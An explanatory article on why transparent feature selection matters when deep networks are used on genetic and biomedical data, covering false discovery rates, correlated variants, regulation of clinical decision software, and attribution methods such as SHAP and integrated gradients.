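# Why transparent feature selection matters in biomedical and genetic studies that rely on deep learning

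## Genes, features and deep networks

In biomedical statistics, a feature is one measured input variable, such as the activity of a gene, a genetic variant or a laboratory value. Feature selection means choosing the features judged to matter for an outcome, such as whether a tumour will respond to a drug. Researchers do it because modern instruments measure far more than anyone can follow up in the laboratory. Deep networks, the layered models behind most of today's AI, make feature selection harder. A network trained on thousands of features may predict an outcome well even though its users cannot tell which features the predictions depend on.

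*Feature selection revisited in the single-cell era* distinguishes feature selection, which leaves the original variables unchanged, from dimension reduction, which combines them into new ones. The difference matters in the laboratory because a biologist can switch off one gene in a cell culture but cannot easily switch off a weighted mixture of 20,000 genes.

### What the data look like

The typical dataset is a table with a row for each patient and a column for each feature. In gene expression data, the columns are genes, roughly 20,000 of them in humans, and each entry is the number of RNA fragments read from that gene (RNA is the copy a cell makes of a gene to use it). In genetic data, the columns are variants, places in the genome where people differ. Most are single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), differences of one DNA letter, and each entry is 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies of the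 rarer letter that a person inherited. For each site in the genome that is measured, methylation data record how much of the DNA in a sample carries a chemical tag that helps turn genes on or off. Health records add diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results from every provider a patient has seen. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* (Rahnenführer, De Bin and colleagues, 2023), a guide for newcomers, calls both molecular data and health records "high-dimensional", with several dozen to millions of variables per person.

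Adding gene measurements to a dataset is easier than adding patients. One tissue sample and one run of a machine give all 20,000 gene measurements at once, while each new patient must have the disease, consent, and stay in the study long enough to have an outcome. Even very large studies have far more variants than participants. Carss, Halldorsson and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants*, found about 1.5 billion variants, roughly 3,000 times the number of people sequenced. Recruiting more people does not quickly close the gap, because each new genome adds new variants. The number of very rare variants was still rising at the full sample size.

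Linear regression, the standard tool, fails when there are far more features than patients. Fitting it amounts to solving one equation per patient, with one unknown per feature plus a constant. With 100 patients and 20,000 genes, infinitely many sets of coefficients can fit the data perfectly, and a perfect fit would still be possible if the outcomes were shuffled at random. Fitting the chance patterns in one dataset is called overfitting, and it is the basic risk for every method below.

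### A thousand hits by chance

The obvious way around the problem is to test one gene at a time. For each gene, the analyst starts with a null hypothesis, such as that the gene is equally active in patients and healthy people. The analyst then computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

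For a single gene, a 5% significance level carries a tolerable risk of error. But if a study tests 20,000 genes, none of which has anything to do with the disease, on average 5% of them, or 1,000 genes, will still appear significant, as Rahnenführer and colleagues point out. The resulting list would look like a list of real findings, with gene names and small p-values, and an inventive reader could find a biological explanation for many of the entries.

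The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For 20,000 genes the threshold becomes 0.0000025, and the chance of even one false hit on the whole list stays below 5%. Geneticists use this approach in genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which test variants across the genome for a statistical link to a disease. Their usual threshold, 5 × 10⁻⁸, is 0.05 divided by a million independent tests, as *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* explains. Earlier studies of hand-picked "candidate" genes used lenient thresholds and produced few reproducible findings, whereas a very high proportion of the signals that pass the genome-wide threshold have been replicated, according to *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies*.

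But the Bonferroni correction also discards many real effects, and a laboratory that plans to check 50 genes anyway can tolerate a few false positives. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed an error measure for that situation. Suppose an analysis selects R features, of which V are false. The false discovery proportion is V/R, or zero if the analysis selects nothing. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of that proportion, or its average over repetitions of the study.

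The FDR can be far above the p-value threshold. Suppose that 200 of the 20,000 genes truly differ between patients and healthy people, and that the test detects all of them. The other 19,800 genes yield 990 false hits at the 0.05 threshold, so 83% of the 1,190 genes on the list are false. Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, warn that people often confuse the FDR with the false positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of unrelated genes that get onto the list, here 5%, while the FDR is the share of genes on the list that are unrelated. A laboratory paying for follow-up experiments needs to know the FDR.

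Storey and Tibshirani's main example compares tumours with mutations in BRCA1 to tumours with mutations in BRCA2, two genes linked to breast cancer. The team that collected the data had tested 3,226 genes and found 51 with p-values below 0.001. About three would pass that threshold by chance, so roughly 6% of the 51 were probably false positives. The team later tightened the threshold and settled on 9 to 11 genes. Storey and Tibshirani instead used the whole spread of p-values. Genes with no real difference produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the number of p-values above 0.5 gives an estimate of how many such genes there are. They estimated that at least a third of the genes differed between the tumour types. The differences were therefore widespread, although most of the genes involved could not be identified from such a small study.

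Benjamini and Hochberg also gave a procedure for keeping the FDR below a chosen level q. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th one with q × i/m. The analyst then finds the largest p-value that falls below its own threshold and selects that result, along with every result that has a smaller p-value. Benjamini and Hochberg applied this to 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart attack treatments, with q at 0.05. The largest p-value below its threshold was the fourth-smallest, 0.0095, compared with 4/15 × 0.05, or about 0.013. The procedure therefore selected four findings, including lower mortality. Only three p-values fell below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033, and the one for mortality was not among them.

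Controlling the FDR at 5% limits the average share of false findings, so the share in any one study can be well above 5%. Rahnenführer and colleagues stress that the rate applies to the list as a whole and supports no definite conclusion about the ten genes a researcher likes best. The original proof of FDR control assumed independent tests. Later work extended it to positively correlated tests, which matters because biological measurements are rarely independent.

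### Correlated features and causes

People inherit DNA in long stretches, so variants that sit close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. This correlation is called linkage disequilibrium. A single causal variant can therefore make many nearby non-causal variants look associated with a disease. A typical GWAS signal covers dozens to hundreds of correlated variants, only a few of them causal, according to the 2026 review *From GWAS Signals to Causal Genes in Chronic Kidney Disease*.

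In a recent study of restless legs syndrome, two reasonable methods singled out different variants near the gene MEIS1. The variant with the strongest association was rs113851554. But a fine-mapping program, which uses association strengths and the correlations between variants to estimate which one is the cause, assigned essentially all of the probability to a neighbour, rs11679120. The squared correlation between the two is 0.80, where 1 means that either variant perfectly predicts the other. Yet *Ancestry-specific and multi-ancestry genome-wide association studies of restless legs syndrome* (2026) reports that, in the European data, the neighbour lost its significance once the analysis accounted for rs113851554. This case is not unusually hard. In psoriasis, the candidate sets from one large study spanned 74,000 DNA letters on average and held dozens of strongly linked variants, and *Psoriasis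 risk allele function in activated Th1/17 cells* (2026) concludes that statistics alone seldom isolates the causal one.

Gene expression data have the same problem for a different reason. Two genes may rise and fall together in expression because a third gene regulates both, or because one acts downstream of the other. Even if only one of them drives the disease, the other will still correlate with it.

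A researcher who asks which features "matter" could mean several things. In prediction, a feature matters if it improves forecasts for new patients, and a stand-in for the cause may do almost as well as the cause itself. In a search for associations, a feature matters if its link to the outcome is real rather than due to chance, and an error rate such as the FDR is the right measure. In a search for causes, a feature matters if changing it would change the outcome, and showing this usually takes an experiment or strong assumptions. A GWAS is designed to find associations. *Genetic Polymorphisms in Rheumatoid Arthritis* (2026) states this explicitly and lists fine-mapping, functional data and experimental validation among the further steps needed to identify a cause.

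Watson (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics*, describes a well-known case in which a model trained on hospital data rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. These patients did survive more often, but only because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. The model worked for forecasting outcomes at that hospital, but anyone who concluded that asthma was protective and withheld intensive care would have endangered patients.

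Watson also distinguishes explaining a model, which means finding the features its output depends on, from explaining nature, which means finding the features the disease depends on. An analysis can correctly identify every feature the model uses and still be wrong about the disease if those features are only proxies for the ones the disease depends on.

### Three kinds of model

A deep network is a chain of layers, each made of simple units. A unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, often one that just replaces negative values with zero:

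h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ + b)

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces the prediction. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the error on the training patients. With 20,000 genes, a modest first layer of 100 units has two million weights. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* that in a linear model, a reader can take the importance of a feature straight from its weight. In the network, each gene enters through 100 weights, and its effect on the output depends on the values of all the other genes, since they help determine which units output zero. This dependence lets the network represent genes that matter only in combination, which is the reason for using one, but it also prevents anyone from reading a gene list off the weights.

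The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty. It picks the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where yᵢ is the outcome of patient i and xᵢⱼ that patient's value for feature j. The left-hand sum is the ordinary squared error. The right-hand one charges a price λ for every unit of coefficient, so a feature keeps a nonzero coefficient only if it reduces the error by more than it costs. Most features fail that test and end at exactly zero, and the rest are the selection. Raising λ shortens the list. Analysts put all features on a common scale beforehand, since otherwise the price would depend on the units of measurement. The weak spot is correlation: given two nearly identical genes, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different set of patients can reverse the choice.

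A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree splits the patients into groups by criteria such as whether a gene's activity exceeds a certain level. It is trained on a different random sample of the patients, drawn with replacement, and each split is chosen from a random handful of features. To rank the features, analysts commonly shuffle one gene's values among the patients and measure how much accuracy drops (permutation importance), or add up how much the splits on that gene improved the separation of the groups (impurity importance). Both methods only rank the features, so someone still has to decide where to cut the list. Correlation also interferes with the ranking. If two genes carry the same information, shuffling one barely reduces accuracy because the other is still there, so both can look unimportant.

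### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

Textbooks sort selection methods by how closely they are tied to a predictive model. A filter scores features without a predictive model and keeps those above a threshold, for example by testing 20,000 genes one by one. Their speed makes filters common in type 1 diabetes studies like those covered by *A benchmarking study of feature screening approaches* (2026), where one instrument can measure tens of thousands of molecules, many of them irrelevant to the question. A gene-by-gene filter cannot detect a gene that matters only in combination with another. The genes it selects also tend to change with the sample, a problem that *A Stability-Oriented Biomarker Selection Framework* (2025) traces to correlated features and small numbers of patients.

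A wrapper trains a model on one subset of features after another and keeps the subset that predicts best. With 20,000 genes there are 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets, so in practice wrappers test only some of them, for example by starting with all the features and repeatedly dropping the weakest. Wrappers can find features that work well in combination, but they are slow, and testing so many subsets on the same few patients raises the risk of overfitting.

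An embedded method selects features while the model trains. The lasso is the standard example, and many authors count random forest rankings as embedded too. These are the most widely used approaches in endometrial cancer research, according to *Integrating artificial intelligence and multi-omics data for precision oncology in endometrial cancer* (2026). Deep networks can also select features during training, through a penalty or adjustable gates on their inputs.

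These methods all produce one list of features for a whole population rather than explaining individual predictions. Watson imagines a patient, Alice, whom a model assigns to an aggressive subtype of breast cancer. The model relies heavily on BRCA1 across all patients, but Alice's result depends on another gene, CXCR6, and hardly at all on BRCA1. A correct list of the model's most important genes could therefore omit CXCR6. Attribution scores, which researchers compute after training, directly measure how much each gene contributed to Alice's result. Researchers who want one list for the population must then choose how to combine the scores from thousands of patients.

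### What makes a selection transparent

Feature selection is transparent if other people can inspect and test its rule, the list it produced and its error rate. The genome-wide threshold in genetics meets all three conditions because the cut-off and the variants that pass it are public, and the chance of a false positive can be calculated. The lasso has an explicit rule and produces a definite list, but it gives no error rate for the features it selects. A random forest ranking also lacks an error rate, and researchers often choose its cut-off subjectively.

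The list of features selected using a deep network depends on the scoring method as well as the network. Watson found in 2021 that methods for explaining trained models generally did not provide standard errors, and that the error control biologists take for granted was largely missing from that field. The main exception he named was knockoffs, synthetic copies of the features that serve as a control group.

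A short list of genes is also easier to test than a long one because almost any laboratory can measure ten genes with PCR, a routine technique for copying and quantifying chosen pieces of DNA or RNA. Using or checking a model that needs the whole genome's activity requires specialised high-throughput equipment.

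## Who asks which features a model uses, and why

Until 2017, fewer than ten papers a year tried to explain AI models of molecular data. In 2022 there were 92. *Explainable artificial intelligence for omics data* (Toussaint, Leiser and colleagues, 2023) collected 405 such papers ("omics" covers large-scale measurements of genes, RNA, proteins and other molecules). The most common approach was to score how relevant each feature was to the model's output, which 166 of the papers did. Outlets in the natural sciences and in computing published 325 of the papers, while biomedical and clinical outlets published only 34. The outlet is only a rough guide to who is asking, since a quarter of the papers came from a single preprint server for biology, but most of this work seems to come from people who study disease or build models rather than those who treat patients. These groups want the features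 for different purposes, and a list that serves one purpose can be useless for another.

### What a laboratory can afford to test

Following up a single genetic finding can take years. In 2007, geneticists linked common variants in a gene called FTO to body weight, and much of the early laboratory work focused on FTO itself. In *FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans* (2015), Claussnitzer and colleagues traced an effect of these variants in fat cells to one DNA letter, which changes the activity of two other genes, IRX3 and IRX5, roughly half a million letters or more away. They confirmed the link by editing that letter in cells from people who carried the risk variant. A laboratory can do this for only a handful of variants. If a network predicts obesity from a million variants and nobody can tell which ones it uses, the laboratory cannot use the network to choose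 which ones to test.

AI may be making the queue of untested hypotheses longer. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists about how AI had changed their work. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Among the scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking AI outputs. Codreanu told Hall that this burden varies by field, because formal rules are enough to check a mathematical proof, but scientists have to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system.

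The survey covered many sciences and all kinds of AI tools, so it is only indirect evidence about feature selection. The scientists also came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. A longer backlog could simply mean that people have more good ideas, but it does make a false entry on a list more harmful. A laboratory with time to test 20 genes a year wastes about two tests if the list has an FDR of 10%. It would waste about 17 with the uncorrected list from the previous section, where 83% of the genes were false.

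### What a clinic can afford to measure

A test for patients has to be cheap and quick, and the number of features largely decides whether it can be. Sweeney and colleagues (2016), in *Genome-wide expression for diagnosis of pulmonary tuberculosis*, searched public datasets covering thousands of genes and ended up with three. Their score for active tuberculosis is

(GBP5 + DUSP3)/2 − KLF2

where each name stands for that gene's activity in the blood, on a logarithmic scale. No deep network was involved, but the reason for wanting a short list is the same. The diagnostics company Cepheid built a prototype cartridge that measures the three genes in blood from a fingertip and gives a result in about an hour. Many of the clinics that see tuberculosis have no equipment for measuring thousands of genes.

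A company developing such a test can choose whichever of two correlated genes is easier to measure, provided the correlation also holds in the patients who will take the test. A drug developer needs to know which of the two genes drives the disease.

### The asthma rule

Another reason for hospitals to look inside a model is that it may have learned something dangerous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, the pneumonia model from the previous section, which scored patients with asthma as low risk.

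In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. A neural network did best, with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression (the version of linear regression for yes-or-no outcomes). AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Another model, trained on the same data, produced explicit if-then rules, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers reasoned that the network had probably learned the same pattern, though nobody had found the problem by examining the network. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they had no way of knowing what else needed correcting, so they chose logistic regression instead.

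Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with data on 14,199 patients and 46 features, using a model that people can read and that is more flexible than logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here p is the probability of death. Each fⱼ is a curve learned from the data that shows how the risk changes with one feature, and each fⱼₖ is a surface for a chosen pair of features. A doctor can look at every curve and surface, and the sum of their values gives the prediction. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with a similar one for patients with a history of chest pain. This time the fix was simple, because an analyst can remove or redraw one term without changing the others. The model reached an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

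A list of the selected features would not have exposed the problem. Asthma is a lung disease and a sensible predictor of pneumonia deaths, so seeing it on the list would have reassured a doctor. Doctors caught the error because they could see that the model treated asthma as lowering the risk, and they knew enough to find that absurd. With 20,000 genes, often nobody knows whether high activity of a particular gene should raise or lower the risk. Reading the features may not help much either when a model has learned to recognise the hospital or the laboratory batch instead of the disease.

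Genetic data also raises a privacy concern. Sokhansanj and Rosen (2025), in *Regulating genome language models*, discuss networks that learn from DNA sequences much as chatbots learn from text. They point out that an auditor cannot easily tell what genetic information about the people in the training data remains in the network's weights. Someone who downloaded the model might be able to extract that information and identify those people. A list of the variants a model needs would let an ethics board judge how much genetic data to collect, but it would not reveal what the network had memorised.

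### US rules on software that advises doctors

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from instruments that record signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
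3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and its current guidance on these criteria is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). For the fourth criterion, FDA (2026) recommends that developers identify the inputs and explain why they are relevant. It also recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and on which data. For each patient, the software should show relevant details and flag problems such as missing values.

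In its example of software that fails the fourth criterion, the agency comes close to demanding a feature list. The hypothetical software reads a woman's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, and suggests options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and provided a summary of its performance. It fails because the clinician cannot tell which information it takes from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

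Software that fails the criterion can still be sold, but as a medical device, so its developer must meet the FDA's requirements for devices. The agency has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, where many rely on deep networks that no clinician could interpret. The guidance is not binding even for software that seeks the exemption, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways. They do not have to publish the model's weights, give an error rate for the selected features, or show that the features cause the disease.

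In the FDA's view, disclosure does not help with urgent decisions, because the clinician has no time to review the basis of a recommendation independently, however well the developer has documented it. The FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved this restriction from the third criterion to the fourth in 2026 but still did not define which decisions are "time critical".

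Genetic software usually fails the first criterion. The FDA counts a file of a patient's DNA variants as a pattern from a signal-recording instrument, so software that reads the file and recommends treatments is a device, however transparent it is. But in one FDA example that can qualify for the exemption, the clinician types in the result of an authorised test for mutations in one gene, EGFR, and the software lists the approved treatments for lung cancer with that result. The FDA also does not intend to enforce device rules on a heart disease risk calculator that uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and an established blood test. If the developer adds genetic variants whose relevance nobody has established, the calculator remains under FDA oversight. A developer who can reduce a model to a few well-understood inputs therefore has a regulatory advantage, although the law does not require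 this.

### The EU AI Act

Two articles of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deal with explanation. Article 13 requires the makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe what the system can provide to help explain its output. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision can, in certain cases, demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

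In 2026, the EU postponed much of the Act through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The final text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not yet in place. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices and laboratory tests, it applies from 2 August 2028.

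Medical products nearly left this regime. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the European Parliament wanted to move all the listed product laws to a part of the Act where most of its requirements do not apply directly, but the final text moved only machinery. Older products still have a large exemption. If a manufacturer lawfully sells the first unit of a diagnostic system before the August 2028 deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting Article 13 as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

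The Omnibus did not change the date for Article 86, so the right to an explanation formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But that right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, and the rules that class those uses as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the right before then. Even afterwards, a patient whose tumour sample a network has classified will have no claim under Article 86 unless the system falls under one of the listed uses.

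Neither article requires a list of features. A manufacturer might satisfy Article 13 with good instructions and a sensible display, and a hospital might satisfy Article 86 by explaining that a doctor weighed the software's score alongside a scan. The Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, so a biologist who uses a deep network to search for disease genes has no duties under either article.

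### A checklist for published models

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they publish a prediction model, and some medical journals ask authors to follow it. The checklist calls features "predictors". Authors should explain how they chose the initial predictors and whether they narrowed the set before building the model. They should define each predictor, say how and when they measured it, and describe how they handled it in the analysis. They should also give enough detail about the full model, such as a formula or code, for others to apply it to new patients, and disclose any restrictions on access.

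A paper can satisfy all of this with a network that takes in 20,000 genes. Its authors would state that they used every gene on the chip, describe how they measured and scaled the values, and release the code. Readers could then run the model, which is valuable, but they might still not know which genes it depends on. The checklist does not require importance scores, an error rate for selected features, or a test of whether a second training run would select the same ones.

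### Does a doctor need to know?

Some researchers think the demand for explanations in medicine is a mistake. London (2019), a philosopher, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors have always used treatments they did not understand. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. In both cases they relied on evidence that the drug worked. Medicine has also had many plausible theories that turned out to be wrong, so a satisfying explanation is weak evidence that a treatment helps. London would apply the same standard to AI by testing how accurate and reliable it is at a specific task and using it only for that task.

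London has a good answer to the obvious objection, which is the asthma case. The model correctly predicted who would die under the care hospitals then gave. No one had tested it as a guide to whom to send home. That is a different task, because asthma patients who are sent home lose the intensive care that kept them alive. On this view, the hospital needs a trial of the new policy more than a readable model.

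That is right in principle, but a trial could easily miss the harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital sends home 1,000 patients whom the model scores as low risk, 50 of whom have asthma. With their usual care, 2% of patients with and without asthma would die, or 20 people in all. Without intensive care, the asthma patients' risk rises to 10%, so five of them die instead of one, and the total becomes 24. Chance alone would commonly move the total by four or five in either direction. Small subgroups like this are common in medicine. The trial would find the problem only if someone had thought to look at asthma separately, and by then patients would have died, whereas looking at a curve takes a few minutes and harms nobody.

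In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticize only explanations of individual predictions that are produced after training. A heat map on a chest X-ray may highlight part of a lung without showing what about that area affected the prediction. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to guess something that fits what they already believe. Experiments in which clinicians saw such explanations suggest that this worry is justified. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, including on patients from other hospitals. But they consider explanation methods useful for auditing a model as a whole, which is how the asthma rule was caught. Their objection to showing doctors heat maps at the bedside therefore doesn't apply to checking a model before it is used there.

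Rudin (2019), a computer scientist, shares their distrust of explanations produced after training, but concludes that high-stakes decisions should rely on models people can read. *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* argues that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model, because one that matched it exactly would make the original model unnecessary. Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features. The pneumonia results support her, since the readable model did slightly better than the random forest. But that dataset had 46 features that doctors had found worth recording, so the results are weak evidence about tumours with 20,000 gene measurements each, and weaker still about images or raw DNA.

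A clinical prediction model needs to be validated on the right patients and for the right task, whether or not anyone can read it. If doctors can read the model, they can also easily check it for hazards they recognise. When a readable model predicts as well as a neural network, a hospital has little apparent reason to choose the network.

### When the list is the result

These arguments apply differently in research. Aspirin helps a patient whether or not anyone understands how it works, but a biologist whose study aims to produce a list of genes gains very little from an accurate network without that list.

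Validating a model's predictions cannot replace a list of the features it uses, or show that the list is right. A model could swap one of the two correlated variants near MEIS1 from the previous section for the other and predict restless legs syndrome almost as well, but someone editing DNA in a cell to find the cause could see a clear effect from one and none from the other. London's preference for testing over explanation and his distrust of plausible theories still apply, but here each selected feature needs testing, usually by experiment.

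Ghassemi and colleagues object that explanations produced after training can misstate what a network uses. A laboratory that trusts such an explanation may spend a year on the wrong gene, but it will eventually discover the mistake, whereas a doctor who acts on one misleading heat map may never find out. An imperfect list of genes from a deep network would be as acceptable as one from ordinary gene-by-gene tests if it came with an error rate.

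Rudin's remedy solves only part of the problem here, because knowing which features a model uses does not settle whether the disease depends on them. She argues that a dataset often allows many different models of about the same accuracy, so some are likely to be simple enough to read. That is encouraging for a hospital that needs one good model, but awkward for a biologist who wants to know which genes matter to the disease. With thousands of correlated genes and a few hundred patients, a great many readable ten-gene models may predict equally well, each using different genes. A biologist who reads one of them learns which ten genes it uses, but not whether another ten would have predicted just as well.

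## Scoring features after a network is trained

A common way to get a feature list from a deep network is to train it on all the features and score them afterwards. An attribution method takes the trained network f and one patient's measurements x = (x₁, …, x_d), and produces a score φⱼ for how much each feature j contributed to the output f(x). Scoring doesn't change the network, so researchers can use it on a network that somebody else has already trained. However, "contributed" has several reasonable definitions, and the same gene can score high under one and zero under another.

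### Gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, often called saliency:

φⱼ = ∂f/∂xⱼ

The gradient for feature j is the rate at which the network's output changes when that feature changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. In a linear model, this is the feature's coefficient. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for every feature, so scoring even half a million genetic variants takes little computation.

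Gradient times input also takes the patient's own value into account:

φⱼ = xⱼ × ∂f/∂xⱼ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the feature were set to zero. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly as the feature goes to zero.

A feature's gradient often does not reflect how much the feature contributes to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply and then levels off. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034. Scores based on this gradient make the feature look nearly irrelevant, although it is the function's only input. This problem is usually called saturation.

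Gradients in deep networks are also noisy, so two almost identical patients can have quite different scores. SmoothGrad is an add-on for any scoring method that averages the scores of n slightly altered copies of the patient:

smoothed φⱼ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ φⱼ(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is a set of random numbers with standard deviation σ. If σ is small, the scores still describe this patient but remain noisy. A larger σ makes the scores less noisy, but they then describe an average over inputs that may not match any real person. With genetic data, even a small σ creates unrealistic inputs, because nobody carries 1.3 copies of a DNA letter.

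### When either gene is enough

Suppose a network's output depends on two genes, A and B, each of which is either inactive (0) or active (1):

f(A, B) = min(1, A + B)

A small network might output 1 if either of two genes is active. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network of this kind to show how scores can fail. For a patient with both genes active, the output is 1.

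Feature ablation is probably the most intuitive score. It replaces one feature with a neutral value, here 0, and records how much the output drops:

φⱼ = f(x) − f(x with feature j replaced)

For gene A this is f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0, and the same holds for gene B. The gradients are also zero, because A + B is well above 1 and a small change in either gene does not change the output. A laboratory that trusted either method would discard both genes, even though removing both would reduce the output to 0.

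Ablating the two genes together would reveal the problem, but researchers would have to know which two to test, and 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs. Wang and colleagues warn of a similar problem inside the network, where several units can carry the same feature, so a perturbation can look harmless.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the changes. With two genes there are only two orders:

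| Order | Change when A is added | Change when B is added |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

Each gene gets half the credit. For d features, the general formula is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The factor in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j.

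Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the version known as SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They considered scores that add up to the prediction, starting from a base value, and that give nothing to a missing feature. They also required that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. Only Shapley values meet all these conditions. The proof shows how to divide the credit once v has been chosen, but not how to choose v.

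That choice is hard because a network needs a number for every input, including the genes that are supposed to be unknown. An analyst can fill the gaps with values from randomly chosen patients, or only from patients who resemble this one on the known genes. Suppose the output is the activity of gene A, and gene B always has the same activity as A but the network does not use it. Filling the gaps at random gives B a score of zero. Filling them from similar patients gives B half the credit, because B's activity predicts the output as well as A's does. The first score reflects only how the network uses the gene, while the second also reflects how the genes vary together in patients. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using similar patients, but several of their approximations assume that features are independent, which amounts to filling the gaps at random. If a paper reports "SHAP values" for correlated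 variants like the pair near MEIS1 without further detail, readers can't tell which method it used.

Approximations are unavoidable because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Twenty features give about a million sets, and 20,000 genes give far too many to evaluate. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews the many approximation methods. One method samples random orders of the features. Kernel SHAP instead fits a weighted linear regression to the network's outputs for a sample of feature sets, and Deep SHAP works backwards through the layers, combining approximate Shapley values for small parts of the network.

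### Measuring change from a baseline

Integrated gradients deals with saturation at lower cost. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline x′, an input meant to represent the absence of any signal. They move in a straight line from the baseline to the patient and average the gradient along the way:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

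Here α is the fraction of the distance covered. In practice, a computer averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

In the two-gene example, the baseline has both genes inactive. Partway along the line, both have activity α and the output is min(1, 2α). The gradient for A is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so it averages ½. Each gene scores ½, as with Shapley values.

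DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, reaches the same answer in one backward pass. It compares each unit's activity for the patient with its activity for a reference input. It then divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input, and uses this ratio in place of a gradient. A network can compute the example as 1 − h, where h = max(0, 1 − A − B). Between the reference and the patient, the sum 1 − A − B goes from 1 to −1, a change of −2, and h goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The ratio is therefore ½. Gene A contributes −1 to the change in the sum, so it contributes −½ to the change in h and +½ to the change in the output.

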